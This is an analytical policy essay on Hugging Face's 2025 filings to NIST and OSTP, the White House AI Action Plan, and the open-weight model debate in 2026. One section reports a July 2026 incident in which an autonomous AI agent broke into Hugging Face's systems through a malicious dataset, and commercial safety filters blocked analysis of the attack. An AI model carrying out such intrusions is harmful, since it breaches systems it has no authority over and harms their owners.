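NIST continued to work on AI standards under Trump. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it develops with public input and then hands to private standards bodies. One covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

In *Hugging Face Response to NIST AI Standards "Zero Drafts" TEVV RFI* (2025), Hugging Face objected that NIST had treated evaluation only as TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). It wanted the standard to cover benchmarks, safety tests, open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour, and studies of what happens when people use a system.

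This objection was partly misplaced. NIST's *Outline* (2025) already used "evaluation" as the umbrella term for verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks whether the system suits a particular use. It treated testing as one method among many and also discussed interviews and other social science methods.

Hugging Face's more specific advice was stronger. It wanted evaluators to check whether a model's score holds up when they reorder the answers or switch from multiple choice to filling in blanks. The WMDP-Bio quiz shows why this matters. Hugging Face also warned about leaked test questions, citing analyses in which about 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved directly from public sources and performance fell by 15% once the leak was closed. The public benchmarks it had asked for in 2024 have this drawback because anyone can find the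 questions. Hugging Face proposed regular checks for leaks, tests that add new questions over time, and rules for retiring tests that are no longer useful.

NIST's distinction between verification and validation is especially useful for openly shared models. The developer of an open-weight model can verify that it matches its documentation, but can't validate it for a hospital or bank whose plans the developer doesn't know. Anyone who fine-tunes the model needs to test it again, because the original results may no longer hold. Hugging Face wanted developers to publish human- and machine-readable test results in model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on its platform. Later users could then build on the earlier tests.

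By 30 July 2026 the evaluation standard was still an outline, but NIST had published a first full draft of a companion standard on public documentation. The draft includes templates for describing datasets and models, which the cards Hugging Face had recommended also describe. NIST accepted comments until 16 September for a revision that it said might be final.

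## The 2025 comments to OSTP on the AI Action Plan

Hugging Face's 2024 filings dealt largely with the risks of AI models and how to manage them. Its comments to OSTP, sent on 14 March 2025, instead asked the government to invest in open AI through public computing, public data and research into smaller models. The AI Action Plan, released that July, backed open models in principle but left out or weakened most of the specific measures Hugging Face had requested.

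### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face grouped its requests under three "pillars". The first was support for open models and open research. The company asked the government to expand the NAIRR pilot, in which Hugging Face took part, into a full programme. It also asked agencies to reserve part of the computing infrastructure they fund so that small research teams and companies could build open-source AI on it.

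The same pillar covered training data. Publishers had begun selling training rights to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and Hugging Face warned that good data now cost about as much as, or more than, the computing needed to train a leading model. Small open developers could not pay these prices. The company proposed tax incentives for organisations that add to public data repositories, federal money for new datasets, and "data trusts" in fields such as healthcare. These measures would also help closed developers, since anyone can train on a public dataset.

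The second pillar was efficient and reliable adoption. Hugging Face argued that many organisations need a cheap model that does one job dependably, and asked for research into moving a large model's abilities into a much smaller one. It repeated its 2024 proposal for an energy rating like the Energy Star label. It also wanted agencies to learn to test the systems they buy, preferably with open evaluations, because nobody can compare the results of developers' private tests.

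To show the need for efficiency, Hugging Face cited an International Energy Agency projection that data centres could use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. That projection was too high, since data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). The agency now expects them to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

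For its third pillar, security and standards, Hugging Face borrowed a practice from software. Some software companies give customers a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Hugging Face wanted model cards and training records to serve the same purpose for AI. If someone had tampered with a dataset, for example, a hospital could check whether any of its models had been trained on it. Fixing the problem would be harder than with software, because a developer can replace a faulty component but cannot easily remove one dataset's influence from a trained model.

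Most open-weight models would not pass this test, since their developers do not publish the training data. Hugging Face's *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), a summary of the filing, addresses this by matching the level of openness to the need. Weights are enough for an organisation that wants to run a model on machines cut off from the internet. The most extensive safety certification also requires the data and training procedures.

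### The 2,000-fold multiplier

In the filing, Hugging Face attributed an "estimated 2000x multiplier effect" to open technical systems. It said that $4 billion invested in them could generate $8 trillion for the companies that use them.

The two sums match those in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by the economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The supply-side value, $4.15 billion, is what it would cost to rewrite all widely used open-source software once. The demand-side value, $8.8 trillion, is what companies would have to spend if each had to write its own version of the software it uses from that group.

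$8.8 trillion ÷ $4.15 billion ≈ 2,120

Suppose a program costs $1,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. Its supply-side value is $1,000 and its demand-side value is $2 million, so the ratio of demand-side to supply-side value is 2,000, the number of users. Spending another $1,000 on a new program would create another $2 million in value only if 2,000 companies wanted that one too.

Most new projects never find so many users. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 5% of developers created 96% of the demand-side value, so the average is a poor guide to the next project's value. The demand-side figure also assumes, implausibly, that if open-source software vanished, each company would rewrite all of it. Many would instead share the cost by buying a commercial product.

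The ratio therefore shows that reusing software saves a lot of duplicated work. It does not predict the return on new public spending, least of all on AI models, which the study did not measure. A leading model can be overtaken by a newer one within months, unlike a popular software library, which can stay useful for decades.

Hugging Face's European evidence implies a much smaller figure. Hugging Face wrote that open source contributed between €65 billion and €95 billion to European GDP in 2018. The European Commission study behind this estimate found that companies invested about €1 billion in open source that year, which gives a ratio below 100. This ratio doesn't strictly measure the return on that year's investment, because the benefits in any year also come from code written earlier.

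The company also cited a survey in which 51% of businesses using open-source AI tools reported a positive return, compared with 41% of those not using them. The difference is modest, and businesses that choose open tools may have more technical staff to begin with. The general economic case for open source is strong, but OSTP can't determine from these numbers how much to spend on open models.

### OLMo 2 and OlympicCoder

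Hugging Face offered two recent models as proof that open developers could match commercial ones. The first was OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its training data as well as its weights. Hugging Face wrote that OLMo 2 matched OpenAI's o1-mini, a model built to reason at length before answering. Ai2 had claimed less when it released the largest OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters. It reported that the model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. Both of those OpenAI models are older than o1-mini and weaker at hard reasoning.

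The second was Hugging Face's own OlympicCoder. The filing describes it in one place as beating the latest Claude model on complex mathematics questions, and in another as beating Claude 3.7 on coding. The coding version is correct. Hugging Face had released OlympicCoder for competitive programming and compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Beating Claude was impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model, but contest problems are short and self-contained, unlike most commercial programming.

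OlympicCoder is also an odd example of American leadership, because it is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fine-tuned on solutions written by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This supports Hugging Face's point that open releases let small teams build on the work of others. It also shows that the benefits of an open release extend beyond the country that funded it.

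Chinese developers have since gained the most from this. Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. He cited a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face by August, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026).

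The filing's claim that open models had "caught up" was true of some narrow tasks but is still too strong as a general statement. Its warning that the United States should invest in open models looks better supported, given how many users have turned to Chinese models.

### What the company stopped talking about

Hugging Face opened its March 2025 filing by saying that good policy would keep AI development "competitive, and aligned with American values". The filing does not mention non-consensual sexual imagery, which Hugging Face had ranked a year earlier as the most pressing risk of open models. It also does not discuss bias or what people can do with a model once they remove its safeguards.

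Much of this change follows from the different questions the agencies asked. NTIA had asked about risks and benefits, while OSTP wanted priorities for a president who had just made AI dominance the national goal. But the new administration was willing to address intimate imagery. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Hugging Face could have repeated its proposals on such imagery without challenging the President's agenda.

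Hugging Face weakened its argument in 2025 by explaining why open models are useful but writing almost nothing about when releasing their weights makes a threat worse. It had set out those conditions in 2024.

Hugging Face's practical requests changed less than its language. It still asked for computing power for researchers, better documentation, outside testing, lower energy use and data rules that respect people's rights. It praised NIST's risk framework, which was developed before Trump returned to office, and asked for NIST to do more to bring experts together.

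Hugging Face returned to some of its older vocabulary in May, when it commented on the government's next research plan for AI. *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan* compares open models, computing and data to roads and electricity, and asks for federal money where private investors see little profit, such as pandemic response and climate modelling. It also criticizes "structural inequities" in access to computing and data. The company asked for NAIRR to become permanent and for long-term studies of AI's effects on jobs.

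The model comparisons also changed. OlympicCoder was now described as outperforming Claude 3.5, an older model than the one named in March, and OLMo 2 as rivalling "similarly sized" GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 models, although OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4o.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted instead

The leading closed developers gave OSTP different priorities from Hugging Face's. *OpenAI's proposals for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws, and for copyright law that lets developers train on protected works. It also called for more data centres and power, export policy that spreads American AI abroad, and faster government adoption of AI.

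OpenAI and Hugging Face were both concerned about access to training data. OpenAI wanted legal freedom to use existing data, which most benefits companies that can collect it on a huge scale, while Hugging Face wanted more public data.

*Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) put national security first. It called for tighter controls on chip exports, stronger security at AI laboratories, a large increase in electricity supply, and government capacity to test models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain, and argued that officials must be able to evaluate such releases quickly.

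Hugging Face wanted public evaluation too, but mainly so that buyers could choose reliable systems. Although an open test lets anyone check the result, a detailed public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. Hugging Face's request for an "explicit mandate" to prioritise open evaluation data would have needed an exception for such tests.

### What the White House adopted

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), dated 23 July, has a section titled "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer and commits the government to a "supportive environment" for open models. FedScoop reported that the plan calls for leading open models "founded on American values" because such models could become global standards in business and research.

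| Hugging Face's request | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Treat open models as a national priority | Adopted | A section on encouraging them, with help for small and medium-sized businesses to use them |
| Share AI expertise across agencies | Adopted | Coordination between agencies and temporary staff transfers |
| A full, expanded NAIRR | Partly adopted | Continued work on the pilot and a "lean and sustainable" operation to follow it |
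| Better access to data | Partly adopted | Scientific datasets and secure access to federal data, but no tax incentives for contributors |
| Open evaluations | Partly adopted | Testing guidance and research on evaluation, but no preference for open tests |
| Public computing reserved for open projects | Absent | A better market in which start-ups and academics can buy computing time |
| Energy ratings for models | Absent | Measures to increase electricity supply |
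| A bill of materials for models | Absent | Security measures that do not include such a list |

The difference on computing matters most for open developers. A start-up that needs a large cluster often has to sign a long contract with a big cloud company. The White House proposed spot and forward markets for computing time, like those for other commodities, where buyers could purchase time for immediate use or agree a price for later. This would help a start-up that has money but cannot commit to a contract lasting years. It would do little for a university team without a budget, and it does not favour developers who publish their work.

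The plan adopted some of Hugging Face's requests, but this does not prove that the company influenced it. No public record links any sentence in the plan to Hugging Face's filing. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, and IBM, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also argued for open models. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had also given officials their own reason to want American alternatives.

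The plan was also less of a break with the Biden years than its tone suggests. NTIA had already recommended against restrictions in 2024, although Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, called the plan a shift from Biden's policy and noted that his order contained little about them. The main change was the reason for supporting open models. NTIA had weighed marginal risks against benefits, while Trump's advisers saw open models as a way to compete with China.

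### The July 2026 attack and the security argument

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safety filters on commercial models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved in the intrusion, Fortune (2026) reported.

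The episode supports the filing's claim that a locally run model can be valuable in sensitive work, because the investigators could examine real attack code without any stolen credentials leaving the company. The episode does not show that open weights make the world safer overall, because an attacker can run the same unrestricted model. Commercial providers could also solve much of the problem by giving vetted security teams fuller access. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

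### Open-weight policy in 2026

The attack came at an awkward time for the Action Plan's promise of a supportive environment. Sources had told Axios that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models (*Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Officials' possible aims included reducing national security risks and slowing the spread of Chinese models, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (2026).

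On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Hugging Face was among the 25 original signatories, along with Meta, Microsoft and IBM. By 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

The signatories repeated several of Hugging Face's 2025 requests: computing for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and common evaluation tools. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique. Hugging Face had used it to make OlympicCoder.

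The letter is franker about danger than the 2025 filing. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". NTIA had warned in 2024 that proof of harm may come too late. Waiting for proof is reasonable for harms that grow gradually, such as fraud, but much riskier with a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

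In early August the White House completed a voluntary framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, following an executive order of 2 June. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that, according to three people familiar with the framework, it would not cover open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as one for models made by US companies. The public could not check either account because the White House had not released the framework by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

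If the reports are right, Hugging Face and its allies avoided even a voluntary burden. One argument for the exemption is that officials can still use tests of the best closed models to anticipate what open ones will soon do. But those tests don't measure how easily users could remove the safeguards from a particular open model. The exemption also departs from NTIA's earlier view that some open models should be tested before release.

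In August, OSTP published its next strategy, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which lists 15 critical areas, including AI and autonomy. Stan (2026) found in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the 24-page document mentions neither open weights nor open-source software. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because the appendix describes the subfields under each area as illustrations, not a complete list. The subfields are also kinds of technology, such as robotics, whereas open weights are a way of releasing a technology. OSTP still owed a separate plan for AI, and an omission there would be stronger evidence.

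Software companies were still lobbying for open models sixteen months after the White House promised to support them. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
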